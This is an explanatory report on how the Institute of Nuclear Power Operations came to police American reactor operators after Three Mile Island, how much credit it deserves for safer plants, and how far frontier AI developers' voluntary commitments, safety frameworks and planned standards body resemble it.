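# Why nuclear self-regulation worked in the United States, and whether its conditions can be reproduced in AI development

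## What happened after Three Mile Island, and what is said to explain it?

American nuclear utilities, the companies that own or run nuclear power plants, founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. They use this private body to inspect one another. INPO has become a standard example of an industry that polices itself with some success, and several writers now want the companies that build the most capable AI models to learn from it. Whether those companies could copy it depends on why it worked for reactors. Explanations usually draw on four conditions: utilities put pressure on poor performers, shared the cost of one another's accidents, depended on a public trust that any one of them could destroy, and feared stricter regulation if they did nothing.

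### The accident and the investigation

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

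The operators did not know this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down, describes their confusion in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The control room instruments indicated that the valve was closed. No instrument measured how much water covered the core, which holds the fuel, so the staff inferred the level from a gauge on a different vessel, the pressurizer. That gauge read high, and the staff reduced the supply of emergency cooling water because they feared it would fill the pressurizer completely. Water no longer covered the core, which overheated and partly melted.

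The accident released very little radiation. The NRC estimates that the roughly two million people around the plant received an average of about 1 millirem above their usual dose, compared with about 6 millirem from a chest X-ray. It did no detectable harm to anyone's health, but public fear rose and the whole industry lost a good deal of trust.

President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. In its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979), the Kemeny Commission examined the NRC as well as the people in the control room. NRC staff at various levels had already raised the possibility that operators who relied on the pressurizer gauge could misread their situation. But the NRC's main offices worked separately and exchanged little information, and the warning "fell between the cracks". *Time*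 magazine's report *Energy* noted that autumn that Metropolitan Edison, the utility that ran the plant, had trained its operators to the NRC's standards, which the commission thought shallow. The NRC proposed to fine the company $155,000, the most the law allowed.

A utility could therefore obey the training rules and still put unprepared people in charge of a reactor. The Kemeny Commission concluded that compliance does not guarantee safety, and that the industry "must also set and police its own standards of excellence". The commission proposed this in addition to strict government standards, not as a replacement for them.

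The commission's other recommendations reflect its view that much of the problem lay in management. It wanted each utility to have a separate safety group that reported to senior executives, and each plant to have a single organisation accountable for it. Only companies that could demonstrate the competence to run a plant should receive an operating licence. The commission also wanted the industry to collect operating experience from all plants and pass on the lessons quickly. Finally, it asked the state agencies that set electricity prices to take account of safety costs, because a utility that cannot recover the cost of a new safety measure from its customers has a reason to delay it.

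The utilities had begun to organise INPO before the Kemeny Commission published its report, although popular accounts say they founded it because the commission told them to. The report describes INPO as "recently created" and suggests that it might carry out the new programme. The formal founding followed in December. According to Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011), a white paper for a federal commission on nuclear waste, INPO evaluates plants, accredits training, circulates the lessons of past incidents and helps members with their operations.

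Government oversight grew in the same years. The NRC lists twelve major changes that followed the accident, including the creation of INPO, "the industry's own 'policing' group". Others include stronger plant designs, new operator training, regular public reports on each plant's performance and at least two full-time government inspectors at every site. Crediting INPO with making reactors safer requires separating its effect from the effects of these other changes.

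### What counts as self-regulation

In self-regulation, an industry sets rules for its members, checks that they comply and enforces the rules, with or without government oversight. Scholars define it slightly differently. Graham and Woods (2005), in *Making corporate self-regulation effective in developing countries*, stress the absence of direct state coercion. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, defines it as "the provision of public goods beyond that required by law", and distinguishes an industry's joint effort from a single firm's efforts.

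Lenox's definition shows the central difficulty, which is that a public good also benefits people who did not contribute to it. If one utility spends heavily on safety and so preserves public confidence in nuclear power, a careless utility benefits from that confidence without spending anything, which economists call free riding. If every utility reasons this way, the industry will issue statements about safety but do little to improve it. Any explanation of INPO's success therefore has to include what stopped the utilities from free riding.

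Arrangements for self-regulation vary widely in strength. The weakest is one company's pledge, which the company can withdraw. A code of practice that a trade association writes for all its members is a little stronger, at least on paper. Nash found in *Industry Codes of Practice* that American trade associations began to adopt environmental codes in the late 1980s, but for years most did little to monitor compliance or punish violations. INPO is much stronger. It inspects its members and can impose sanctions on them, and although no statute created it, the NRC reviews its plant assessments. Private bodies backed by law are stronger still. For example, federal law requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency.

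### Where the four conditions come from

The main scholarly source on INPO is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees. It describes what Rees calls communitarian regulation, in which the companies in an industry act as a community with common standards and hold one another to them. The title refers to the utilities' situation after 1979, when each one's future depended on how the others ran their plants. According to Stoneturn Consultants, Rees found that in the first two decades of nuclear power a "fossil fuel mentality" prevailed among utilities, which ran reactors much like coal plants and had little sense of how much more management attention a reactor needs. INPO set out to change this mentality.

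Much of INPO's reputation rests on this one book. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill cited it extensively and recommended INPO as a model for offshore drilling. Stoneturn Consultants relied on it for INPO's first fifteen years, supplemented by a presentation from INPO's chief executive, because they could not arrange a meeting with INPO in the two months they had. Rees did not depend on INPO's goodwill, because he obtained its internal documents from the Tennessee Valley Authority, which must answer freedom-of-information requests because the federal government owns it. His evidence is good, but the favourable verdicts of Rees, the commission and Stoneturn should not be counted as independent, since all three rely on it.

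Rees widened the argument three years later with the legal scholar Neil Gunningham. Gunningham and Rees (1997), in *Industry self-regulation*, claim that self-regulation can be effective and efficient "at least in some contexts", and that economists had overlooked it because they study individuals more than groups. They look at it from five perspectives:

- mediating institutions, the bodies that stand between single companies and the state
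- industrial morality, an industry's shared sense of how its members ought to behave
- institutionalizing responsibility, which means building that sense into companies' routines
- institutions responding to external pressure
- the roles of the state and of third parties

The four conditions overlap with these perspectives without matching them, and each has its own trail of sources.

Peer pressure is the influence that companies and their chief executives exert on a poor performer through comparison, criticism and loss of standing. The idea comes from Rees, who devotes a chapter to "communal pressure". According to Stoneturn Consultants, INPO grades every plant and announces the best and worst at an annual meeting of the industry's top executives, a method the firm calls "management by embarrassment".

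Under the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents, every reactor owner must help pay for a major accident at any other owner's reactor. Each owes a retrospective premium, an insurance payment that falls due only after such an accident. The Substack writer aashishreddy argues that this shared liability gave every operator a stake in the safety of every other, and links INPO to the resulting incentive to watch one's peers. That is a reasonable inference, but an essay on a personal newsletter is weak evidence for a causal claim about the 1980s. No chapter title in Rees's book refers to liability or insurance. According to a passage that Stoneturn Consultants take from the book, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, urged in 1992 that chronic poor performers "should face the threat of insurance cancellations". This counts against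 the claim, because the committee would hardly have needed to urge it if insurers were already making operators feel that threat.

Shared reputation is public trust in an industry as a whole, so one company's accident harms the others. Rees's title expresses this idea, and people inside the industry hold it too. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, from E&E News, reports that the utilities built INPO on the premise that one accident could ruin every nuclear company, and quotes an INPO executive who still calls the danger a "risk to the entire industry".

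The threat of regulation motivates companies that expect the government to impose something worse if they fail to act. Rees, as cited by Stoneturn Consultants, also says that the nuclear industry founded INPO partly to escape stricter rules from the NRC. The motive is common elsewhere. Lenox observes it in industries that promised to cut pollution in the hope of avoiding costly legislation.

Together, the conditions address the problem of free riding. Shared liability and shared reputation give each utility a reason to care how other utilities run their reactors, and peer pressure gives it a way to influence them. The threat of regulation gives the industry as a whole a reason to act.

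However, the list of four seems to be a composite. Peer pressure, the common fate of the utilities and the wish to avoid the NRC come from Rees, while the claim about liability comes from writers on insurance. None of the works discussed here gives all four as the explanation for INPO's success, so it would be a mistake to cite the list as Rees's finding.

The four conditions that later writers assembled all appeal to a company's interests, and they also leave out industrial morality. Rees's book has a chapter on it, before the one on communal pressure, and it is one of Gunningham and Rees's five perspectives. If the utilities improved partly because their managers came to believe that running a reactor carelessly was shameful, then an industry could meet all four conditions and still not improve as much as the utilities did.

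### Who applies the case to AI

Frontier AI developers are the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that international rules could concentrate on five to ten very large companies, assuming progress continues to require ever more computing power. That is far fewer than the dozens of utilities that founded INPO, which should make free riders easier to notice.

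Most comparisons between AI and nuclear technology have little to do with power plants. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and sorted them into four problem areas. Three concern the early history of the atomic bomb, strategy between rival states, and international treaties and agencies. The fourth, which Hatz describes as relatively new and rather optimistic, concerns safety regulation within a country, and INPO belongs there.

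Critics of the analogy point out that software is intangible and hard to monitor, that AI develops faster, that private companies lead it whereas governments led early nuclear research, and that there is no agreement on how dangerous it is. Hatz replies that comparing unlike things can still be useful because it supplies concepts, warns against past mistakes, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a fair defence of much of the literature, but not of proposals to copy INPO, which depend on AI resembling nuclear power in whatever respects made INPO work.

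Simpson, Ortega and Trager come closest to addressing the question in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They use regulatory documents, incident statistics and case histories to draw eight lessons from voluntary safety programmes, four from aviation and four from nuclear power. From these they derive five recommendations for AI industry consortia and two for national regulators. They think voluntary programmes can use AI companies' expertise without burdening the companies excessively. They start from the premise that industry consortia were "key to improving safety outcomes" in both fields. For nuclear power, this is hard to prove because the NRC expanded at the same time.

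Trout has developed the liability argument. Hatz cites Trout's 2024 paper on nuclear liability law as a precedent for catastrophic AI accidents, including its rules on who must pay, up to what limit and with what insurance. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which would gain customers if legislators adopted the idea.

Two opinion articles brought the case to a wider public in the autumn of 2026. David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California San Diego, wrote in the Los Angeles Times that AI companies should build an oversight consortium modeled on INPO, starting with the big firms that work in the United States. He sits on INPO's independent advisory board, which he discloses, but is not an INPO employee. He argues that nuclear self-regulation worked because the industry supplied the best experts and because every firm knew that one bad performer could destroy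 public confidence in all of them. He brings up the threat of regulation when he turns to finance, biotechnology and aviation, and does not discuss liability.

Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath, argued in Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that the leading AI companies have become "hostages of one another". He recalls that public support for nuclear power fell sharply after Three Mile Island. He presents self-regulation as self-preservation rather than altruism, but concedes that it can turn into a cartel or a public-relations exercise.

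Bhardwaj and Victor agree on the remedy. Bhardwaj holds that private coordination works only within a wider system of public authority, with the state in the background as enforcer. But Victor suspects that AI's biggest problem may be that the American government can no longer intervene credibly. If both are right, AI companies could copy INPO's inspections in every detail and still end up with a much weaker institution than INPO.

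The history alone cannot show which conditions were indispensable, because all of them were present in one industry over the same years. We can still ask whether AI developers already have each condition, could create it, or lack it. They have it if someone can document that it affects their behaviour today. They could create it if a decision by the companies, their insurers or a legislature would bring it about, as with an insurance pool. In that case, it also matters who would have to decide and what they would give up. They lack it if it depends on a fact about nuclear power that no contract or statute can supply. No agreement could make the public blame every AI company for one company's accident, for example.

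## How does INPO work, and did it make reactors safer?

INPO sends inspectors to every American nuclear plant about once every two years and grades what they find. American reactors have run far more reliably since INPO began. But much else changed in the same decades, and the strongest claims for INPO come from people who have worked for it or who rely on it.

### How INPO evaluates a plant

In 2010, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected them all in much the same way. For each inspection, it sent a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, a third were industry employees on loan to INPO for 18 to 24 months, and the rest joined for that one inspection and could not work for the utility being inspected. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site and a week writing up the results, and often another week going over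 them with INPO's president.

INPO tries to see a plant under strain. Some observers come before the evaluation, for instance while the reactor is shut down for refuelling and the workload is high. During the evaluation, an operating crew handles abnormal and emergency conditions in a control-room simulator, the kind of situation in which the operators at Three Mile Island failed. Other team members watch maintenance workers, engineers, chemists and radiation-protection staff, and attend fire and emergency drills when the schedule allows.

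The team compares what it sees with good practice at other plants and with INPO's Performance Objectives and Criteria, standards that cover 15 areas of a plant's work. INPO writes these standards with the utilities and intends them to exceed federal rules. An NRC inspector checks whether a plant complies with particular regulations, while an INPO team judges how well people run it. The team also assesses safety culture, which INPO defines as the values and behaviours that make nuclear safety the overriding priority.

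INPO ends each evaluation with a list of weaknesses and a single grade from 1 (best) to 5. In 2010, about 40 percent of plants had a 1, 40 to 50 percent had a 2, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or 4. A 5 meant operating problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

The team tells the utility's chief executive the results at an exit meeting. It often adds impressions that it cannot yet back with data, so that the company can act before performance suffers. The chief executives of the other utilities learn the grade at an annual conference. The plant then writes a plan to fix each problem, and INPO checks whether it has done so.

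INPO describes how this has changed in its part of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. Full teams of roughly 18 to 25 people now review plants under the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an international counterpart whose Atlanta centre INPO runs. Since 2021, INPO has made a smaller visit two years after each full review. The basic team for these visits has four members, including one from another plant, and grows if the plant has problems. A plant that performs well therefore sees a full team only about every four years.

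INPO now does more of its work between visits. In 2014 it began monitoring plants' data continuously. Each of its monitoring leaders follows about six plants, looks for early signs of decline and sends the managers a summary twice a quarter. INPO places each plant in one of three categories, from routine monitoring to full monitoring, in which the plant must follow a recovery plan with outside help. It evaluates each utility's head office separately every six years, because executives there decide on budgets and staff.

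If a utility will not cooperate, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the utility's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership.

INPO's work depends on people lent by the industry. It has a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues, and about 375 staff, including those on long-term loan. It expected the industry to lend it another 650 people for short assignments in 2025. They bring recent experience of running a plant and take home what they have learned from other plants.

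### Who may see the results

Members must keep INPO's reports inside their own organisations and may not use them to gain a competitive advantage. INPO also expects members to keep its documents out of lawsuits. When INPO circulates a lesson from a plant, it removes the plant's name.

There are a few exceptions. The insurer that the utilities jointly own receives the evaluation reports. The NRC gets some of the operating data, and its staff may observe an evaluation if the utility agrees. If INPO learns that a plant has broken a federal rule, it first tells the company to report the violation. If the company does not, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out.

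Defenders of secrecy usually argue that it makes people candid. An engineer will admit a mistake more readily to a colleague from another plant if journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers can't read about it later. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking INPO's judgment. If the grades were public, researchers could test whether plants with poor grades later had more trouble, and whether plants improved more after an evaluation than they would have without one.

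### Training and lessons from other plants

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 addressed the shallow training standards that Three Mile Island had exposed. In response, the NRC let INPO take the lead in writing training criteria and accrediting each utility's programmes, instead of issuing detailed rules itself, according to *The Regulatory Environment*, part of a late-1980s National Academies study of human error in nuclear safety. The NRC only reviewed INPO's accreditation system.

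INPO staff examine the training programmes, but a separate National Nuclear Accrediting Board, which includes former NRC executives, makes the decisions. The board renews accreditation every six years and can put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. The NRC adopted its own training rule in 1993 and regards the board's standards as meeting it. Accreditation separates the people who help a plant from those who judge it more clearly than INPO's other activities do.

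INPO shares operating experience in response to an older failure. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio with a reactor from the same manufacturer as the one at Three Mile Island. According to the Kemeny Commission, the pressurizer gauge rose and the operators cut back the emergency cooling water, as the crew at Three Mile Island would do 18 months later. No serious harm followed at Davis-Besse, because the reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power and the operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes.

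An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel. The company and the NRC both investigated, but neither told other utilities how their operators should respond, so the crew at Three Mile Island had to work out the problem for themselves.

Today a plant would have to report such an event through INPO. Members send the most urgent reports within six working days of discovering a problem, and send complete reports within 90 days. INPO's analysts look for events that could happen elsewhere and issue their own reports at four levels of importance. Reports at the two highest levels contain recommendations that every member must act on, and inspectors check during site visits whether each plant's response has worked. Reports at the lower levels are for information only.

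The last step matters most. In 1977 at least two organisations had the relevant facts on paper, so a shared archive alone might not have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO also requires plants to respond and sends someone to check that they have.

### What improved

James Ellis, a retired admiral who ran INPO until 2012, summarized the results as "63/92, 7/0, 1/6th", without labels, in a presentation titled *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015). The numbers fit three measures that the industry has long used. The share of maximum output that plants were available to produce seems to have risen from 63 to 92 percent. Automatic emergency shutdowns at a typical reactor seem to have fallen from about seven a year to none, and workers' combined radiation dose to a sixth of its former level.

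Government figures for electricity output show a similar rise. According to the Energy Information Administration, American reactors produced about 56 percent of their maximum output in 1980, 66 percent in 1990 and 88 percent in 2000. After that there was little left to gain, because reactors have to stop for refuelling. The median plant in Ellis's presentation stayed between 90.9 and 92.0 percent from 2007 to 2014.

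Stoneturn Consultants found that the average recorded radiation dose per worker in nuclear plants had also fallen, by more than 90 percent since Three Mile Island. In 2008 only five workers, all at one facility, received more than 2 rem, although the NRC allowed 5 rem. The firm also estimated that the risk of serious injury or illness from work in a nuclear plant was a quarter to a fifth of that in plants burning fossil fuels, but it had warned that data on occupational safety are unreliable, so this comparison is less reliable than the dose records.

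INPO's recent account is vague about the most worrying incidents, which the industry calls significant events. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission report, INPO writes that unplanned and extended shutdowns have become much rarer, that safety systems work more reliably and that far fewer plants have low grades, but it gives no figures for any of these. It does admit several reversals, including a rise in significant events linked to engineering in 2014, a rise in operating errors in 2016 and a rise in emergency shutdowns in 2024.

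These numbers mostly measure reliability, which is related to safety but not the same. A well-maintained plant tends to be safe and to run without interruption. But shutting down is sometimes the safe thing to do, and managers judged by their shutdowns have a reason to put one off. Utilities also had a commercial motive to reduce shutdowns. INPO's Jeff Place told E&E News that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

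The United States has had no accident like Three Mile Island since 1979. This is weak evidence that INPO made reactors safer, because such accidents were too rare before 1979 for anyone to say how many INPO has prevented.

### The MIT simulation

The study that sounds most like a direct test is *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations* (Khan, 1998), a master's thesis from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Khan built a computer model of how information moves through the nuclear industry, including how INPO runs its own organisation and deals with utilities, and connected it to an existing model of a single nuclear utility. Kent Hansen, one of Khan's advisers, had earlier supervised another simulation from the same department, *System Dynamics Analysis of Financial Factors in Nuclear Power Plant Operations* (Turek, 1995).

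Both belong to system dynamics, a method that represents an organisation as quantities that change over time and affect one another. In a model of a power plant, breakdowns might add to a backlog of repairs that takes up engineers' time, and tired engineers might let more equipment break down. If INPO's information helps the engineers prevent some breakdowns, the model can show how the benefit spreads through the plant.

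In 2026, E&E News summarised MIT research that is almost certainly Khan's thesis. According to that summary, INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at maximum output, even when the work was aimed at safety rather than efficiency.

This result explains how INPO could help but cannot establish that it did. Khan set out to depict INPO's "learning effect" on a utility more accurately, so the computer model already assumed that utilities learn from INPO. To measure the effect, a researcher would need plants that had less of INPO's help or none, and there were no such plants because every American nuclear utility is a member.

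That may change as new companies enter the industry. By April 2026, only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. If some of these companies operate reactors without INPO, researchers will have a rough comparison, because the new reactors differ greatly from the old ones.

### What else could explain the improvement

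The NRC's own reforms after Three Mile Island are the most obvious rival explanation for the improvement in safety, because they reached the whole industry at about the same time as INPO's programmes. In the late 1980s, the National Academies' panel knew of no research on whether detailed NRC rules or self-regulation improved safety more, and called this "a serious omission". It suggested comparing cases where the NRC had imposed a rule with cases where it had left the matter to the industry.

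Some improvement would also have come with practice, even without INPO. American utilities ordered 237 reactors between 1965 and 1978, by Ellis's count, so in 1979 many plants were new or unfinished and many crews had never run a reactor before. But the effects of practice and of INPO overlap, because much of INPO's work consists of helping plants learn from each other's experience. Equipment also wears out as plants age, which counteracts the gains from practice.

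Closures can improve the average without making any plant safer. Suppose nine reactors each have one emergency shutdown a year and a tenth has eleven. The average is two, and it falls to one if the tenth closes. Owners closed about a dozen American reactors between 1989 and 1998, some of them troubled. Closures cannot explain most of the progress, though, since more than a hundred reactors stayed open and the typical plant improved too.

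The change economists have studied best is the restructuring of the electricity market. From the late 1990s, many utilities whose power prices were set by the state sold their reactors to companies that competed in a market. There were good reasons to worry about this. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, a Union of Concerned Scientists study of ten plants using data from November 1996 to January 1998, warned that owners were cutting costs to compete while equipment wore out faster than expected.

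In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), the economist Catherine Hausman found that reactors became safer and produced more electricity after they were sold to new owners. She compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at reactors that were not sold, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a new NRC rule. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram associated deregulation and the concentration of ownership with a 10 percent rise in operating performance, mainly from fewer and shorter outages.

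INPO oversaw the reactors in both of Hausman's groups, so membership cannot account for the difference between them. Her result shows that an owner's incentives and management still mattered a great deal under the same inspectors. But the sales can explain at most part of the rise in output, which had already gone from 56 to nearly 90 percent of the maximum by 2000, when most of the sales were recent or still to come. The prospect of competition may have spurred managers in the 1990s, but it cannot explain the gains of the 1980s.

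INPO's own success stories have a similar weakness, because INPO intervenes when a trend is unusually bad, and such trends often improve on their own. Between 1999 and 2003, the number of serious failures in plants' main generators doubled, and emergency shutdowns from generator trouble rose from about two a year to about five. INPO started special review visits in 2004 and suspended them once performance improved. The visits may well have worked, but performance might also have improved without them.

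### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the plant whose warning had gone unheeded in 1977, found a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water, which contains boric acid, had leaked through a crack for years and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the reactor's pressure. Stoneturn Consultants rank this near miss and Three Mile Island as the best-known failures in the industry's record.

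INPO had been evaluating plants for two decades by then. The reactor kept producing power while the acid ate through its lid, so the danger did not show up in figures on output and shutdowns. Government oversight failed too. The NRC had inspectors at the plant, and in late 2001 it let the owner postpone the inspection that eventually exposed the damage.

In *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004), the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) blamed plant culture for safety events at nuclear plants. It wrote that problems had developed gradually and that people could have prevented the events, or made them less severe, by recognising the problems sooner. It set out eight principles, including that staff should question assumptions and investigate anything abnormal, and warned against relying on a narrow set of performance indicators.

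The document does not cover INPO's evaluations of Davis-Besse or give the plant's grade. If INPO graded the plant highly, its inspectors missed years of decline, and better inspections would be the remedy. The inspectors may instead have noticed the decline and graded the plant poorly but been unable to make the owner act, which would call for stronger sanctions. Anyone who wants to copy INPO would need to know which happened, but the confidentiality rules prevent them from finding out.

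In 2003, INPO responded to the discovery by launching a programme of visits devoted to leaks and corrosion in reactor cooling systems, which it had previously reviewed less systematically. Its system for learning from mistakes worked, but only after the damage had come within a fraction of an inch of causing an accident.

### How much credit INPO deserves

Nobody can quantify how much INPO contributed to reactor safety, but the case that it helped is strongest for training and the sharing of operating experience. The Kemeny Commission had identified both as failings before INPO began working on them. INPO then took charge of accrediting training, because the NRC chose not to, and required plants to act on lessons from other plants. These changes very likely improved safety to some degree.

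Plant evaluations probably also helped. Ho Nieh, the chair of the NRC, told E&E News that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" and credited it with making today's level of safety possible. He is well placed to compare the two, but he has also cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer inspections by his own agency. Even intrusive evaluations can leave a serious danger in place for years, as happened at Davis-Besse.

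INPO has the weakest claim to credit for the rise in output, the most impressive of the figures. Owners profited directly from keeping their reactors running, and the studies of deregulation show that results changed with ownership even though INPO's oversight stayed the same. Ellis, who has every reason to defend INPO, told his audience in 2015 that self-regulation is "not perfect and not sufficient". The evidence supports the moderate claim that INPO made a real contribution to safer reactors, but the regulator was changing at the same time, and no one has yet separated their effects.

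## What have AI developers set up to regulate themselves?

AI developers have nothing like INPO yet. By early December 2026 the leading companies had their own safety policies, and several had promised to let outsiders check their work. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a joint standards body, which does not appear to have opened. The most ambitious of these plans date from the second half of 2026, so there is almost no record of how well they work.

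### The 2023 commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Inflection made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to test their systems for major risks, such as risks to biosecurity and cybersecurity, and to have independent experts do part of the testing. Some commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account, according to AllSides' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023).

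The other promises concerned security and openness. *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, lists protection against hackers and disloyal employees, help for outsiders who find weaknesses, and ways to mark AI-generated content. The companies also agreed to publish what their systems can and cannot do, and to study the harm AI might do to society. Nine more companies had signed by the summer of 2024.

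In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues scored all 16 companies on the eight commitments. They used a detailed rubric and gave credit for what each company had publicly disclosed about its conduct. The average score was 52 percent, and OpenAI did best with 83 percent. The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. The average score there was 17 percent, and 11 companies got zero.

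A zero means that a company disclosed nothing that earned credit. It may still have guarded its weights well, and it has good reason not to describe its defences to thieves. Wang and colleagues could not inspect the companies from inside, as an INPO team does, so their scores measure openness more than safety. They recommended that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in enough detail for others to verify it.

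### The Frontier Model Forum and safety frameworks

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, shortly after making the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum supports safety research and publishes advice on how to test and secure models. In 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

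That agreement is the closest thing AI developers have to INPO's exchange of operating experience. But unlike INPO, the Forum does not send anyone to check whether a member has acted on a warning. The unheeded warning from Davis-Besse in 1977 shows why such checks matter.

Each developer's most detailed rules are in its safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities the developer treats as dangerous and what safeguards they require. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks.

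OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* is an example of how AI developers regulate themselves. It covers three dangerous kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, called High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. If it reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. A group of OpenAI staff reviews the test results and safeguards and advises the company's leaders, who decide.

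The company that wants to release a model also sets the thresholds and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Other developers use different thresholds, which makes comparison hard. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI also said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is the free-riding problem again, since a company that takes precautions alone may lose business to one that does not. INPO's members have less reason to worry about this because they all answer to the same written standards.

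### The planned standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a common American body to test leading models before their public release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the stockbrokers' self-regulator. He expected the cost to be substantial, because the body would have to attract excellent engineers and pay for the computing power that large-scale testing needs. He thought the money should "likely mostly come from industry", as CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports.

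OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to set up an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that day that companies needed to coordinate to have enough time to develop AI safely. He also called for "a great culture of transparent reporting" about accidents. However, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere had just accused the big American companies of forming a cartel.

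Most of what is known about the plan comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. Its article *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September, cited them as saying that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) repeated the story for The Next Web but noted that the outlet had not verified it. The three companies' joint work is documented, but the details below are what insiders told reporters in September.

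A Chinese summary of the story by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists four tasks for the new body:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- writing rules on how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- certifying independent auditors

Common standards and certified auditors would fill gaps that the 2023 commitments left. A company that promises "independent testing" can currently choose almost any tester and any test. With both in place, outsiders would at least know what the phrase meant.

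The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some of this testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up and wanted to supplement the government's tests. The division of work between the two organisations was also undecided.

Membership was also unsettled. The planners did not expect to evaluate Meta or the many developers of open-source models at first, though the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The new body would set the threshold for which models need evaluation. This is a significant power for an organisation founded by three competitors, and some people in the industry feared the body would keep smaller developers out. INPO avoided most of this argument because it is clear which companies run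 reactors, and every US nuclear utility is a member.

The working group considered well-known outsiders for the top jobs, including Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the Trump White House on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden; and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Its candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached some of the people on its list.

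Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had originally wanted the government involved. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, but the plan stalled. Stan attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration, and 李 to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Both may be true. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before it would take any further part.

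The body's enforcement powers, budget and final list of members had not been announced. Those features made INPO more than a forum, so it is too early to know whether the new body will resemble INPO or a forum. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, and said that companies and politicians sometimes respond to public worry by setting one up.

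### Evaluators inside the companies

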